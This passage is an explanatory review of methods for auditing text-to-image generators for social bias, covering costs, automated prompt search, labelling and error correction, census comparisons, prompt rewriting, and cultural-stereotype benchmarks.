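| 40 prompts × 10,000 | 400,000 | $2,400 | $21,200 | $84,400 | 56 days | 14 days |

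Customers who can wait for their pictures may pay half as much through OpenAI's batch service, according to Pixazo's *GPT Image 2 API Pricing*. A university group or a newspaper can afford the first two designs. Going from 100 to 385 pictures per prompt nearly quadruples the bill, which may be worth it for a few main comparisons but rarely for all 150 prompts. Running the second design by hand in an app would take 250 hours at one prompt a minute.

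Auditors have to send more requests than the number of pictures they need, because generators refuse some of them. When Dai and colleagues sent their neutral prompts to Google's Nano Banana 2, 21.2% of requests returned no picture. At that rate, an auditor needs about 127 requests to get 100 pictures. Most of the missing pictures were for prompts about race, religion and profession, so the returned pictures were not a random selection. A trial run with a few pictures for every prompt would reveal such a pattern before the auditor spends most of the budget.

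### BGPS: steering a language model towards biased prompts

With templates, auditors can only find biases they thought to look for. *TIBET* automated part of this work by finding possible biases for any starting prompt and testing for them with altered versions of that prompt. Newer methods also search for the prompts themselves.

Bias-Guided Prompt Search (BGPS), which Plitsis and colleagues developed, looks for prompts that don't mention a person's gender or race but still produce mostly one group. To find prompts that lead to men, for example, it works as follows:

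1. A language model, Mistral 7B, gets an instruction to write a prompt for a photo of a person without mentioning gender. It has to continue a fixed opening such as "A photo of a person working as a".
2. The language model proposes 100 ways to extend the text by one token, which is a word or part of a word.
3. For each extension, the image model works on ten half-finished pictures. A small classifier reads the numbers in the middle layer of the network and estimates the probability that each finished picture would show a man.
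4. The program gives each extension a score: log P(text) + λ × log(average probability of a man). P(text) is the probability of the text according to the language model, which keeps the prompt close to natural English. A larger λ puts more weight on bias.
5. The program keeps the ten best texts and returns to step 2, until the prompts are complete or reach 20 tokens.

Searching for a full prompt takes about 20,000 passes through the image model, or 2.4 minutes on an H100, a powerful data-center chip. The program doesn't have to finish any pictures during the search.

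For the test, Plitsis and colleagues generated 100 prompts with each method, discarded any that gave the gender away, and made ten pictures from each of the rest. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two versions of it that other researchers had modified to reduce bias, one by retraining and one by adjusting the network as it runs, a method called DiffLens. The table gives the share of men:

| Source of the prompts | Original model | Retrained version | DiffLens version |
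|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Language model, ordinary instruction | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model told to favor men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| BGPS, λ = 100 | 91% | 76% | 67% |

Retraining had worked on the prompts that people wrote, but BGPS shows that prompts with a little more context still produced 76% men. When the target was women, BGPS reached 66% women on the original model, compared with 46% for the language model told to favor women.

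Results on four other models were mixed. With SDXL, the best BGPS setting reached 95% men and 83% women, while simply instructing the language model to favor each group reached 90% and 50%. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two methods were about level for men, but BGPS did better for women, by 64% to 44%. On Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the instruction did better for both groups, by 81% to 68% and 79% to 71% for men. To save computing power, Plitsis and colleagues ran the searches on those two models with one half-finished picture instead of ten, which may have weakened BGPS. Still, an auditor should try the instruction first, because it needs no access to the model's internals.

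BGPS does need that access, and someone also has to train a classifier for each image model. It works on open-weights models, but an outsider can't run it on ChatGPT or Gemini.

Some of the published examples are weak. One describes a doctor "deeply committed to her patient's well-being", which states the doctor's gender. A prompt about a violinist in a sunlit studio appears both in the list of prompts that favor women and in the list of balanced ones, with women in 56% of the pictures. Because each prompt has about ten pictures, averages over many prompts are far more reliable than the figure for any single prompt.

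### MineTheGap: breeding prompts

Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MINETHEGAP*, describe a search that needs only finished pictures. It is a genetic algorithm, meaning that it keeps the best candidates from each round and makes altered copies of them for the next:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes 15 short prompts on varied subjects.
2. For each prompt, the image model makes 15 pictures, and the language model writes 15 more specific versions of the prompt. For "a photo of a doctor", these include a female doctor, a male doctor and a doctor in an emergency room.
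3. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches a picture, compares every version with every picture. The program turns the results into a bias score.
4. The program keeps the five prompts with the most biased scores. The language model writes two altered copies of each, such as "a dentist in a clinic" from the doctor prompt.
5. The language model adds five new random prompts, which makes 15 again, and the process returns to step 2. The program keeps a list of the most biased prompts from all rounds.

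The score asks whether the pictures cover the range of things the prompt could mean. For each of the 15 specific versions, the program finds the picture that matches it best, and then takes the fourth-lowest of those 15 values, A. It does the same in the other direction, finding the best version for each picture, to get B. If no picture shows a female doctor or an emergency room, A will be low. The score is:

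bias score = ½(A + B) / average match over all pairs

A lower score means more bias. Using the fourth-lowest value allows for a few versions that no picture matches.

To check the score, Cohen and colleagues used it to rank 40 occupations by how biased Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures were, and compared this ranking with how unevenly men and women hold those jobs in the United States. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match, against 0.68 for an earlier method. It fell to 0.63 and 0.62 when they replaced CLIP with two similar models, so the advantage over the earlier method depends on the choice of model. They also asked people to compare pictures from a mined prompt with pictures from a random one, and collected 30 responses for each of 40 such pairs. A majority found the mined prompt less biased in only four pairs.

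The search also did better than asking the language model for 15 new random prompts in each of 25 rounds. But it mostly found a lack of variety in settings and scenery. For example, FLUX.1 Schnell always put a playing dog on grass. That could annoy a user, but it isn't representational bias. To look for social bias, the auditor has to tell the language model to vary only details such as gender, race and age. With that restriction, the search found a prompt for which FLUX.1 Schnell drew only male scientists.

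A weak point is that the language model's versions of a prompt can contradict it. For "a landmark in daylight", one version was "a futuristic cityscape in artificial light". An image model that correctly draws daylight would lose points for not producing that version. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may be biased and that the score can reflect only what CLIP can detect.

In principle, an auditor could run MineTheGap on a commercial system through its API, but 25 rounds require 5,625 images. At OpenAI's prices, these would cost about $34 at low quality or $298 at medium, and generating them would take 19 hours at five images a minute. Cohen and colleagues did 50 separate runs per model, which would cost nearly $15,000 at medium quality. It would be cheaper to search on a downloaded model and buy images only for the best prompts. Their results give this approach some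 support, since prompts mined on one open model also had fairly biased scores on the other three.

### Worst cases and typical use

Both methods look for extreme results. BGPS chose the prompts behind its 91% figure for producing men, so the figure doesn't estimate the share of men that users of Stable Diffusion see.

In the conference abstract of *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis and colleagues answer that such prompts "may be entered by a typical user", and contrast them with the output of an older search method, which includes "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody". They also argue that hand-written test sets are themselves unlike real prompts.

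The reply is only partly convincing. In their test, GPT-5 rated the prompts for plausibility. Those written by people scored 3.80, BGPS prompts scored 2.82 at λ = 10 and 2.60 at λ = 100, and the older method scored 1.74. BGPS prompts are much more natural than gibberish but odder than what people write. Even a perfectly natural prompt may be one that hardly anyone types.

Rare prompts can still help developers fix a model. In a small experiment, Plitsis and colleagues gave the retrained version of Stable Diffusion further training on prompts that BGPS had found. A new search for prompts that favor men then reached 47% men, compared with 71% without the extra training.

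An auditor who wants to know how common a bias is should also test prompts that the search rejected. Dai and colleagues did this for their own benchmark. From 4,705 sets of prompts, they had kept the 1,831 whose neutral pictures leaned towards a stereotype. When they made new pictures for 300 of the kept sets and 300 of the rejected ones, 61.2% of the kept sets and 8.7% of the rejected ones leaned towards the stereotype. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 29% for the whole collection, less than half the rate in the benchmark. This is still not the rate in everyday use, because the collection came from lists of known stereotypes, not from users' requests.

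## Turning images into measurements of bias

To report that 85% of the lawyers in a sample are men, an auditor has to decide which pictures show a man. The pictures can be labelled by people or by an attribute classifier (a program or model that labels images), and both make mistakes. Other measurements use skin colour or the similarity between pictures instead of such labels.

### Labels from people

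Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, generated 6,000 pictures with three open-weights models and had two people label the gender of the person in each. On average, the labellers could not tell in 12.48% of the pictures, because the picture showed no person, a crowd, or somebody's back. An auditor who labels every picture "male" or "female" is therefore guessing for about an eighth of them.

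Researchers usually report how far two labellers agree as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Lyu and colleagues' labellers reached 0.86. For *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), two people labelled figures in videos from OpenAI's Sora 2. They always agreed on gender. On race they agreed only 68% of the time, a kappa of 0.53, and the study dropped race from its analysis. On age they agreed 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38. Because nearly all the figures looked 20 to 30, the labellers would often have agreed by chance, about 82% of the time according to the formula.

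A more basic objection is that nobody can tell a person's race or gender from their face, and a generated face has no ancestry or identity for a label to match. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) acknowledges this and limits its claims to perceived gender and race. Three people labelled each video, with "Other" and "Can't answer" among the options, and the majority determined the final label.

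Labelling people by how they appear is reasonable when the worry is stereotypes, since viewers also react to appearance. But the results then depend on who does the labelling, and American labellers may sort faces differently from Brazilian ones. Perceived labels also miss traits that aren't visible, such as many disabilities. Lyu and colleagues counted only men and women because the tools they were testing offered no other categories.

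### Classifiers and vision-language models

Lyu and colleagues ran seven automatic detectors on their hand-labelled pictures. They scored each image model by how lopsided its pictures were:

bias score = average over all prompts of |men − women| / (men + women)

A score of 0 means equal numbers of each gender for every prompt, and 1 means that each prompt produced only one gender. Based on the human labels, Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.752, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.730, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 scored 0.631.

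A detector called CLIP-Prob labelled gender correctly in 98.2% of the clear pictures it kept, but it gave Dreamlike a bias score of 0.801, which is 27% too high, and ranked the least biased model second. CLIP-Prob discards any picture where its confidence is below 90%, and this removed four-fifths of the usable ones. Part of the error arose because only three or four pictures per prompt were left, and small samples can look lopsided by chance. A generator that draws men and women equally often would score 0.375 on average with four pictures per prompt, compared with 0.18 with 20.

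Plain CLIP has the opposite fault and assigns a gender to every picture, including those with nobody in them. FairFace detects faces first and came within 6% of the true score for all three models. Lyu and colleagues then built their own detector, which removes pictures without a clear face or with several people before CLIP labels the rest. The detector came within 1.3%, but they tested it on the same pictures whose errors had guided its design.

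Newer audits often use a vision-language model, which takes a picture and text as input and responds in text. Auditors can ask it about almost anything, such as whether someone looks poor, but the answers are less reliable for things that are hard to see. When Dai and colleagues had people and two of these models rate pictures for stereotypes, the ratings correlated at 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age, but at only 0.51 and 0.60 for the remaining categories. Even in the visible categories, some ratings differed greatly. People gave a picture of someone driving a golf cart an average rating of 4.25, while Qwen3-VL gave it 0.

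Errors on unclear pictures may also favor one gender. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) describes this tendency. If a model labels a construction worker seen from behind as a man by default, it exaggerates the stereotype the auditor is trying to measure.

One safeguard is to use several models and keep only the pictures on which they agree. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) did this with three models to label perceived race in photographs from the web, and two people labelled 648 images as a check. In an audit, however, this method removes ambiguous faces, which are part of what the generator produces.

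### Correcting the count

An auditor who knows how often a labeller errs can correct the total without knowing which pictures it got wrong. Suppose the auditor wants the share of women. Sensitivity is the fraction of women whom the labeller counts as women, and specificity is the fraction of men whom it counts as men. The measured share mixes correct and incorrect labels:

measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

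Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a labeller with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 labels 30% of the people pictured as women, the true share is 0.20/0.85, or about 24%. In 1,000 pictures, there would be about 235 women, of whom the labeller correctly labels 223, and 765 men, of whom it mislabels 77 as women.

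*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains how epidemiologists use this 1978 formula to correct the results of disease tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction when AI models grade other models' answers.

In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) applied the same correction to image generators. In one test, human labellers classed 64.2% of the faces from StyleGAN2, an older face generator, as women. A classifier with about 97% accuracy gave a share of 61.0%, which the correction raised to 63.8%. The original error, about 5% of the true value, was larger than some improvements in fairness that earlier papers had reported. Prompt wording may be a bigger problem than labelling errors. When Teo and colleagues changed "one person"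 to "a person" in a Stable Diffusion prompt, the share of women in the hand-labelled pictures rose from 23% to 55%.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because the error rates come from a limited number of hand-labelled pictures. Edwards and colleagues give the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

variance = [m(1 − m)/n + a(1 − a)t²/n₁ + b(1 − b)(1 − t)²/n₂] / (a + b − 1)²

Here m is the measured share, t the corrected share, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. The labeller processed n pictures, and people checked n₁ women and n₂ men by hand. In the example above, 1,000 pictures would give a margin of about ±3 points if the auditor ignored labelling errors. With 100 women and 100 men checked by hand, the corrected share is 24%, ±6 points. Making a million more pictures would reduce the margin only to about ±5 points, so the auditor should spend the time checking more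 labels instead.

False positives distort a measured share most when the category is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures show a wheelchair user, and the labeller has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. It finds nine or ten of them and wrongly adds about 50 of the other 990. The measured share is 6% instead of 1%, and about five out of six wheelchair labels are wrong. In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data could not rule out a true share near zero. If the measured share is below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number. That can happen by chance, or because the error rates used are wrong for these pictures.

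Error rates measured on one model's output may be wrong for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied AI judges that marked two language models' answers to exam questions. On the biology questions, using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident result that put the wrong model ahead. Image labellers can also be inconsistent across models. FairFace's bias score was 1.5% too high for Stable Diffusion XL and 5.6% too low for Dreamlike. Teo and colleagues got good corrections using error rates from real celebrity photographs, but they worked with close-up faces. An auditor comparing generators should hand-label a sample from each one.

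### Colour and similarity

Skin tone can be measured without racial categories. Mucher and colleagues used a network that finds the skin in a picture, averaged the colour of those pixels, and converted it to CIELAB, a standard way of describing visible colours with three numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 to 100, a* runs from green to red, and b* from blue to yellow. The hue comes from the last two:

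hue angle = arctan(b*/a*)

A hue angle of 0° is red and 90° is yellow. These continuous values can reveal differences within a racial group. They also avoid the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to classify how skin reacts to ultraviolet light and which distinguishes light tones better than dark ones. The main weakness is lighting, because a pale face in shadow can have the same L* as a darker face under a flash. Asking for ID-style photos, as Mucher and colleagues did, should reduce this problem but won't remove it.

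Similarity between pictures can show whether a system draws everyone in a group alike. A neural network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for pictures that look alike. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Mucher and colleagues define a homogeneity gap:

homogeneity gap = average similarity within a group − average similarity to pictures outside it

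They calculated it once with CLIP, which covers clothes, style and background, and once with a face-recognition model. A large gap shows that the pictures resemble one another, but someone still has to look at them to find out how. Part of the gap may also come from the face-recognition model, which could be worse at telling some groups' faces apart. Running the model on photographs of real people would show how much of the gap it causes.

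### The Mucher audit

Mucher and colleagues designed their audit for American public institutions, such as a school district choosing an image generator, and argue that the law limits what these buyers can demand. In 2023 the Supreme Court repeated that racial balancing is "patently unconstitutional", and a public body might also be compelling speech if it required an AI company's generator to show a fixed share of lawyers as Black. Publishing measurements looks legally safer. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected to a California rule that made companies judge whether their content could harm children, but a Texas court later left in place a duty to disclose how platforms' algorithms work.

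The choice of prompts follows the same reasoning. American courts and agencies have accepted indirect evidence of discrimination, such as an employer's bias against "ethnic" names or a bank's refusal to lend in certain neighbourhoods. The audit therefore prompts with surnames, places and occupations, which correlate with race, rather than with race itself. Mucher and colleagues argue that labelling the resulting pictures by race is acceptable because it serves an investigation and gives nobody a benefit or a burden. Their analogy is plausible but untested in court, since none of the cases they cite concerned a generated picture.

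Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted each of the 45,000 pictures into White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. Mucher and colleagues then compared the shares for each prompt with US census data, using the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |generated share − census share|

A distance of 0.31 means 31% of the pictures would have to change group to match the census. With 100 pictures, a system that matched the census perfectly would still typically score between 0.02 and 0.06 by chance.

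| | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from census, all prompts | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| Average lightness (L*) of people labelled Black | 48.0 | 50.1 | 31.5 |
| Average CLIP similarity | 0.500 | 0.592 | 0.614 |

All three models underrepresented Black people relative to the census. Imagen was the most extreme, with 172 of 15,000 pictures labelled Black. It underrepresented Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%, and its images of people from Baltimore were overwhelmingly of white people. For occupations, it overrepresented white people by 20%.

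An auditor who reports only each model's distance from the census would miss how the models' images differ. Flux and Imagen were almost equally far from the census, but Imagen's skin tones were lighter and more uniform. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census and had the widest range of skin tones. It drew more Asian people than the US data predict, for example as CEOs and actors, though Mucher and colleagues note that its results look more like the world's population.

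In all three models, pictures labelled Black resembled one another more than pictures of other groups did. The gap was largest for Flux, at 0.110 for faces. For Imagen, average similarity between faces was 0.405 for the darkest skin tones (L* below 40) and 0.183 for the next band, but only 40 pictures were in the darkest band. Mucher and colleagues also checked whether Flux gave Black people in better-paid jobs lighter skin, and found no statistically significant link.

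To check the labels, two members of the team classified 300 randomly chosen pictures. Their kappa was a respectable 0.786 with each other and 0.715 on average with Gemini. For the Hispanic category, a multi-labeller version of kappa was only 0.463, and Gemini often chose "Hispanic" where the two people chose "White". This casts doubt on the finding that Imagen generates too many Hispanic people for place names. The finding that Stable Diffusion generates too few is stronger, because Gemini's error would make such a shortfall look smaller.

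The check was also too small for rare results. A random sample of 300 from the 45,000 pictures would include only about one of the 172 Imagen pictures that Gemini labelled Black. If Gemini had mislabelled 1% of Imagen's other pictures as Black, nearly 150 of the 172 would be mistakes. Imagen's shortage of Black people would then be larger than reported, and the average lightness of 50.1 would mostly describe people of other groups. One person could check all 172 pictures in an hour.

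Mucher and colleagues acknowledge that race has no ground truth in a generated picture, that lighting affects the skin measurements, and that the benchmarks apply only to the United States. The comparison is also weak because census respondents report their own race, whereas Gemini classifies it from appearance. Even photographs of a perfectly representative group of Americans might therefore not match the census. Running Gemini on photographs of people who had stated their race would measure this mismatch.

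Others can repeat the method on newer models. The University of Virginia's *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias* offers a paid run of 15,000 pictures on any model hosted on Replicate.

### Choosing a yardstick

For the prompt "a person who works as a software developer", all three models came close to the census figures, with a combined distance of 0.25. Their images showed few Black or Hispanic people, who are also few in the real profession. The result therefore passes a test against population statistics but fails one that requires equal shares of each group.

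Neither standard covers what happens when a user asks for a Black software developer. Auditors can test this with paired prompts, where the standard is that the system follows both requests in a pair equally well.

Auditors can also compare a model's output with its training data. In one study that Smith and colleagues cite, women made up about 25% of the engineers in a model's training images but only 10% of those in the images it generated.

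The paired test is the easiest to defend, since hardly anyone thinks a system should ignore an explicit request because of the person's race. The other two involve a choice about what pictures are for. Mucher and colleagues point out that about 5% of American lawyers are Black and let each institution decide whether a generator should reproduce that share. Smith and colleagues rightly complain that most papers adopt a 50/50 split or workforce statistics without saying why. They also warn that a system can reach 50/50 and still serve one group badly.

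Separate counts for race and gender can hide bias in how a system represents groups defined by both. A system could draw half its doctors as women and half as Black without ever drawing a Black woman. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representations for Text-to-Image Models*, Jung et al. (2025) measure the largest deviation across such overlapping groups from a reference population that the user chooses.

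### Matching the test to the use

*Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 ways researchers have measured gender bias in generated pictures. Of these, 28 start by labelling people's gender, three compare embeddings, and seven examine a later effect, such as how often a filter flags pictures of women as sexual. Twenty-six focus mainly on faces. The typical measurement therefore assumes that gender is visible, usually that there are two genders, and that the bias is in who appears. It would miss the bias of a system that drew equal numbers of male and female doctors but put all the women in the background.

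Luna and colleagues argue that the same skew matters more in some settings than in others, and propose matching the audit to the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. For classroom illustrations, which they treat as minimal risk, counting men and women may be enough. Pictures for health campaigns carry limited risk but reach many people, so the auditor should also look for stereotyped roles and sexualised women. A police tool that draws suspects is high risk. If the prompt "the person who robbed me" always produces a man, the picture could mislead an investigation, so they recommend all three kinds of measurement.

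In Luna and colleagues' framework, auditors would record these choices on a card listing the setting, the way bias might appear, an example of harm, the harms to test for, and the measurements. This would help a reader see why an auditor chose one test over another. Luna and colleagues have not yet tried the framework in a real audit. It covers only gender, and its cards have no field for a pass mark.

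Smith and colleagues want anyone who claims a system is fair to set a pass mark in advance and account for uncertainty when applying it. Suppose the rule is that women must make up 40% to 60% of the lawyers, and that the whole margin of error must fall inside that range. With 100 pictures and perfect labels, a system that scored exactly 50% would just pass. With the labeller from the earlier example, the margin would grow to 11.5 points and the same system would fail. Even if the auditor knew the labeller's error rates exactly, the system would need about 133 pictures to pass.

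## Hidden steps between prompt and image: rewriting and refusal

A language model may rewrite a prompt before the image model receives it, and a filter may block some requests. Often both happen, but an auditor who counts the men in 100 pictures of lawyers usually assumes that neither did.

### What a rewriter adds

Prompt revision usually makes a short request longer. Urman and colleagues gave GPT-Image-1.5 the prompt "a lawyer in Finland", written in Finnish. The revised prompt described a stylized illustration of a lawyer in a dark suit and tie, with a briefcase, snow-dusted buildings and a hint of the Finnish flag. Imagen 4 rewrote "a couple" as a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset, and specified their hair, their clothes and the wet sand.

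Prompts are rewritten mainly to add detail. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* says the added detail improves picture quality, and warns that pictures may match the prompt less well without it. OpenAI likewise has its chat models revise prompts "for improved performance". In its example, a user asks for a cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf", without making clear which animal wears the scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals should be cute and friendly.

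Rewriters also translate prompts. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every revised prompt in English, whatever language the user wrote in, while GPT-Image returned 52.6% of its revised prompts in other languages. Translation can remove details the user specified. If a rewriter turns the feminine German noun "Anwältin" into "lawyer", the image model may draw a man.

A third use of rewriting is to make the people pictured more varied. DALL-E 3 rewrote "a family" as a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father and three children: a Black girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. Rewriting can also serve safety. For example, Kayser-Bril reported that DALL-E 3 replaced a German candidate's name with a generic description.

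If the provider returns the revised prompts, an auditor can use them to find out where a skew comes from. Suppose 100 requests for a lawyer produce 66 pictures of men. The revised prompts specify a man 50 times, a woman 30 times and no gender 20 times. If the pictures follow the text, the image model determined the gender in only 20 cases, and 16 of those pictures show men. The rewriter specified a man in about 63% of the prompts where it added a gender, compared with 80% men for the image model, so the rewriter made the gender split more balanced. Searching text for "man" and "woman" also takes less work than labelling faces and is more reliable.

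### Who can see the revised prompt

Google let its API customers partly see and control rewriting. The rewriter was on by default for Imagen 4, but Google Cloud customers could turn it off. Those who left it on received the revised text only when their own prompt had fewer than 30 words, so an auditor who adds a long style instruction to every prompt could miss the revisions. Mucher and colleagues added such an instruction when they audited Imagen 4 Fast, which Google Cloud lists among the models with rewriting on by default. Unless they turned it off, the rewriter may account for part of the bias they measured in that model.

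Google's documentation also shows that one prompt can lead to several rewrites. In its example, a customer asks for two pictures of a raccoon in formal clothes, in the style of Van Gogh. The first revised prompt puts the raccoon in a tuxedo and the second in a suit with a black jacket. An auditor needs to save the revised text for every picture, even when all the requests are identical.

Access to revised prompts has shrunk. Urman and colleagues planned to include xAI's system in their study, but xAI stopped returning the revised text around March 2026, before they could collect any data. The system still rewrote prompts but left the field for the revised version empty. The study therefore covered only OpenAI and Google. All three models in the study have since passed their shutdown dates, and of the routes it used, only OpenAI's chat-based channel still returns revised prompts.

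The Gemini models that replaced Imagen instead reason through complex prompts in a "thinking" step and make interim pictures to refine the composition before the final one, according to Google's *Nano Banana image generation*. Such a model may set the lawyer's age or clothes during that step, and an auditor may have no single revised prompt to compare with the original.

### The suspension of Gemini's images of people

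In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people because of a hidden adjustment for diversity. It had added image generation, based on its Imagen 2 model, to Gemini about three weeks earlier. Users then posted pictures with obvious historical errors. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) reported that Gemini had drawn racially diverse groups of Nazi-era German soldiers and added people who weren't white to pictures of the American Founding Fathers. The pause began on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

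Google published its explanation the next day. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid problems with earlier generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted a request for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people, because its users come from all over the world.

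Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes for the failure. The tuning for variety didn't allow for requests that clearly called for a particular group, such as people in a specific historical setting. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts as sensitive. Google promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on.

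Raghavan's account of the case mentions only "tuning", although the case is often cited as an example of prompt rewriting. Tuning could mean extra training of the image model, instructions to the chatbot, prompt rewriting or a combination. Users who saw the soldiers could not tell which step had put them there. The feature would have scored highly on a test that measured only how varied the people were, so Google also needed test prompts for which varied results would be wrong.

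### The WORLDVIEW benchmark

Urman and colleagues built WORLDVIEW, a set of prompts for testing what rewriters add about different cultures. It starts with 280 short English descriptions of everyday things, such as "a living room", with 20 for each of 14 subjects, including housing, religion, politics, work and policing. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds wrote the descriptions together to avoid building a Western view into the wording.

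The team then made a version of each prompt for 31 pairings of a language and a place, such as Italian and Italy. The pairings cover 15 languages, and some places appear more than once. Switzerland, for example, has German, French and Italian versions. Google Translate produced the translations, and native speakers checked them. Each version names the place, as in "a living room in Italy". Together with the 280 originals, this makes 280 + 280 × 31 = 8,960 prompts.

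The team sent all of them to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 and analysed one revised prompt for each. They translated GPT-Image's non-English rewrites back into English before comparing them.

The first score borrows an idea from linguistics. The default member of a category often needs no label, while others get one, as when people say "nurse" and "male nurse". Linguists call the labelled form marked. The contextual markedness score measures how far a revised prompt moves when the user names a place:

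markedness = 1 − cosine similarity(revised prompt without a place, revised prompt with the place)

The formula compares embeddings of the two texts, and a score of 0 means no measured difference. The team averaged the scores over all the prompts for each pairing.

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35) and Germany. Finland with Finnish had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African places were close behind. The systems agreed only moderately on the order. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, was between 0.57 and 0.67, so any two systems put roughly 80% of pairs in the same order. The length of the revised prompt explained less than 0.1% of the variation.

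Urman and colleagues conclude that the systems treat the United States as close to the default. The ranking supports this, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret. The American prompts differ from the originals only in naming the country, while the Finnish prompts are also in another language, which may affect how the rewriter responds. The embedding model could also score American descriptions as more similar to descriptions that mention no place.

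The score also has no baseline. Two rewrites of the same prompt can differ, as the raccoon example shows, so part of the American score is probably ordinary variation. The team requested five pictures per prompt from DALL-E 3 and could have measured this variation by comparing the revised prompts from those identical requests.

A high score isn't necessarily a fault, as Urman and colleagues point out. A living room in Morocco should differ from one in Sweden.

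### Flattening and stereotypes

The second score measures whether a rewriter uses the same few words for everything in a place. Urman and colleagues calculated this cultural flattening score as follows:

1. They listed the words that the rewriter had added to each prompt, leaving out place names and common filler words.
2. They scored each word with TF-IDF, a formula from search engines that gives a high score to words that are frequent in one document and rare in the others. Here, a document was all the words that one system had added for one pairing.
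3. They calculated prevalence, which is the share of the different added words that had a high TF-IDF score. The cutoff was the top quarter of scores in that system.
4. They calculated spread, which is the share of prompts to which the rewriter had added at least one of the ten highest-scoring words.
5. They averaged the two:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Suppose a rewriter adds 1,000 different words to the Swiss prompts, 180 of them are distinctive, and at least one of the top ten appears in 252 of the 280 revised prompts. Then prevalence is 0.18, spread is 0.90, and the flattening score is 0.54.

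Swiss and Nordic pairings scored highest. Finland paired with Swedish reached 0.55 in GPT-Image, and all three Swiss pairings scored above 0.48 in every system. For these places, only 15–22% of the words the rewriters added were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet", appeared in 77–96% of the prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

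The score is an ordinary average of prevalence and spread, which doesn't penalize an imbalance between the two, although Urman and colleagues chose it for that purpose. They write that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening. Yet a place with 0.18 and 0.90 scores 0.54 and outranks one with 0.35 and 0.65, which scores 0.50. A geometric mean (the square root of the product) would reverse the order, with scores of 0.40 and 0.48. Switzerland therefore tops the ranking because of its very high spread. That figure is striking on its own and easier to explain than the combined score.

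The team then read the 20 most distinctive words for each pairing and system to see whether they matched known stereotypes. For Egypt they found "pyramid", "sphinx" and "pharaonic", and for Mexico "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus". DALL-E 3 depicted a person doing sports in Egypt as running along the Nile with the pyramids behind them, and an Australian opposition politician with a koala in front of them.

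The team relied on its own judgement for this step, without outside raters or a count. The lists are also less uniform than the best examples suggest. GPT-Image's ten most distinctive words for Mexico include "tacos" and "cactus" but neither "sombrero" nor "mariachi". Its list for China includes "tidy", "locate" and "see", which are probably left over from machine translation. The American lists also contain clichés, including "picket", "eagle" and "baseball" in DALL-E 3.

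A provider might fairly reply that someone who writes "in Finland" wants the picture to look Finnish, since a person in Helsinki who wants a picture of a lawyer would rarely name the country. But that doesn't explain why the same scenery turns up in prompts about advertising and politics. An auditor could test how much of the scenery is due to the place name by sending the Finnish prompts without it.

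### Does the rewriting cause the stereotypes?

Words from the revised prompts also show up in descriptions of the pictures. Urman and colleagues used a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, to describe every picture, then identified the most distinctive words in the descriptions. On average, 33–46% of these words, depending on the system, were also among the most distinctive words in the revised prompts. The rewriting may not have caused this overlap, because an image model might draw pyramids for any prompt about Egypt, whether or not a rewriter mentions them.

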